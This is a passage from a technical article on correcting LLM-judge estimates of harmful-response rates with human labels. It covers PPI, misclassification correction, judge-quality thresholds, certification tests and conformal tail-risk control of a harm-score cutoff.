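The model alone gives the wrong answer despite having the smallest margin, because that margin covers only sampling error. PPI is about as precise here as 640 human labels alone would be. The last row uses the approach from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which estimates how often the model correctly classifies harmful and harmless responses and uses those rates to correct its average. In the example, the model catches 40% of harmful responses and raises no false alarms, so the corrected estimate is 2%/0.4 = 5%. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is more precise than this approach in large samples.

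PPI isn't always better than the human labels alone. Suppose the model had flagged only 4 of the 20 harmful responses, along with 4 harmless ones. The corrected rate would still be 5%, but the margin would grow to 2.2 points. PPI++, a refinement, gives the model's predictions less weight when they are unreliable, and would reduce the margin to 2.0 points.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests using a model judge only if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The squared correlation is 0.39 in the first example and 0.09 in the second. Arawjo's software also doesn't report corrected results when there are fewer than 15 human labels. The correction is needed even when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on uncorrected scores gave false findings,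 and for many measures of agreement the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

Feng and colleagues designed a test for certifying that a harmful rate is below a chosen threshold. It estimates the model's detection and false-alarm rates from the human labels and allows for the uncertainty in both. In the first example, it would certify a rate below 10% but not below 8%, while PPI or the human labels alone would support a rate below 7%. PPI also usually did better in their experiments, which included an Alpaca model on Safe RLHF data, but their test also shows how the model used to detect harm fails. Developers planning to train against that model would benefit from knowing that it misses 60% of harmful responses.

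### Limiting severe harm with human ratings

Human ratings can also correct a tail constraint. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, leave the language model unchanged and choose a cutoff for the learned harm score. For each calibration prompt, the model generates several responses and people rate how harmful each is. For any cutoff, the method discards the responses that score above it and records the worst human rating among those left for each prompt. It then picks the highest cutoff that keeps an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of these worst ratings within the target.

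For a new prompt, the system samples responses until one scores below the cutoff. Because the calibration used the worst remaining response for each prompt, developers can choose among the remaining responses in any way, including by learned reward. With enough calibration prompts, the guarantee holds no matter how poorly the learned scores match human ratings. A less accurate scoring model makes the system discard more responses, which takes more computing time.

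The method therefore addresses sampling error, spread and model error together, as long as users' prompts resemble the calibration prompts. However, the experiments used a toxicity classifier in place of human raters, and a deliberately biased version of it supplied the learned scores. The CVaR stayed within the target on held-out prompts even when the rank correlation between the classifier's scores and the biased scores was only 0.57. The researchers set the cutoff using 6,000 prompts with up to 32 responses each, so repeating the experiment with people could take up to 192,000 ratings.
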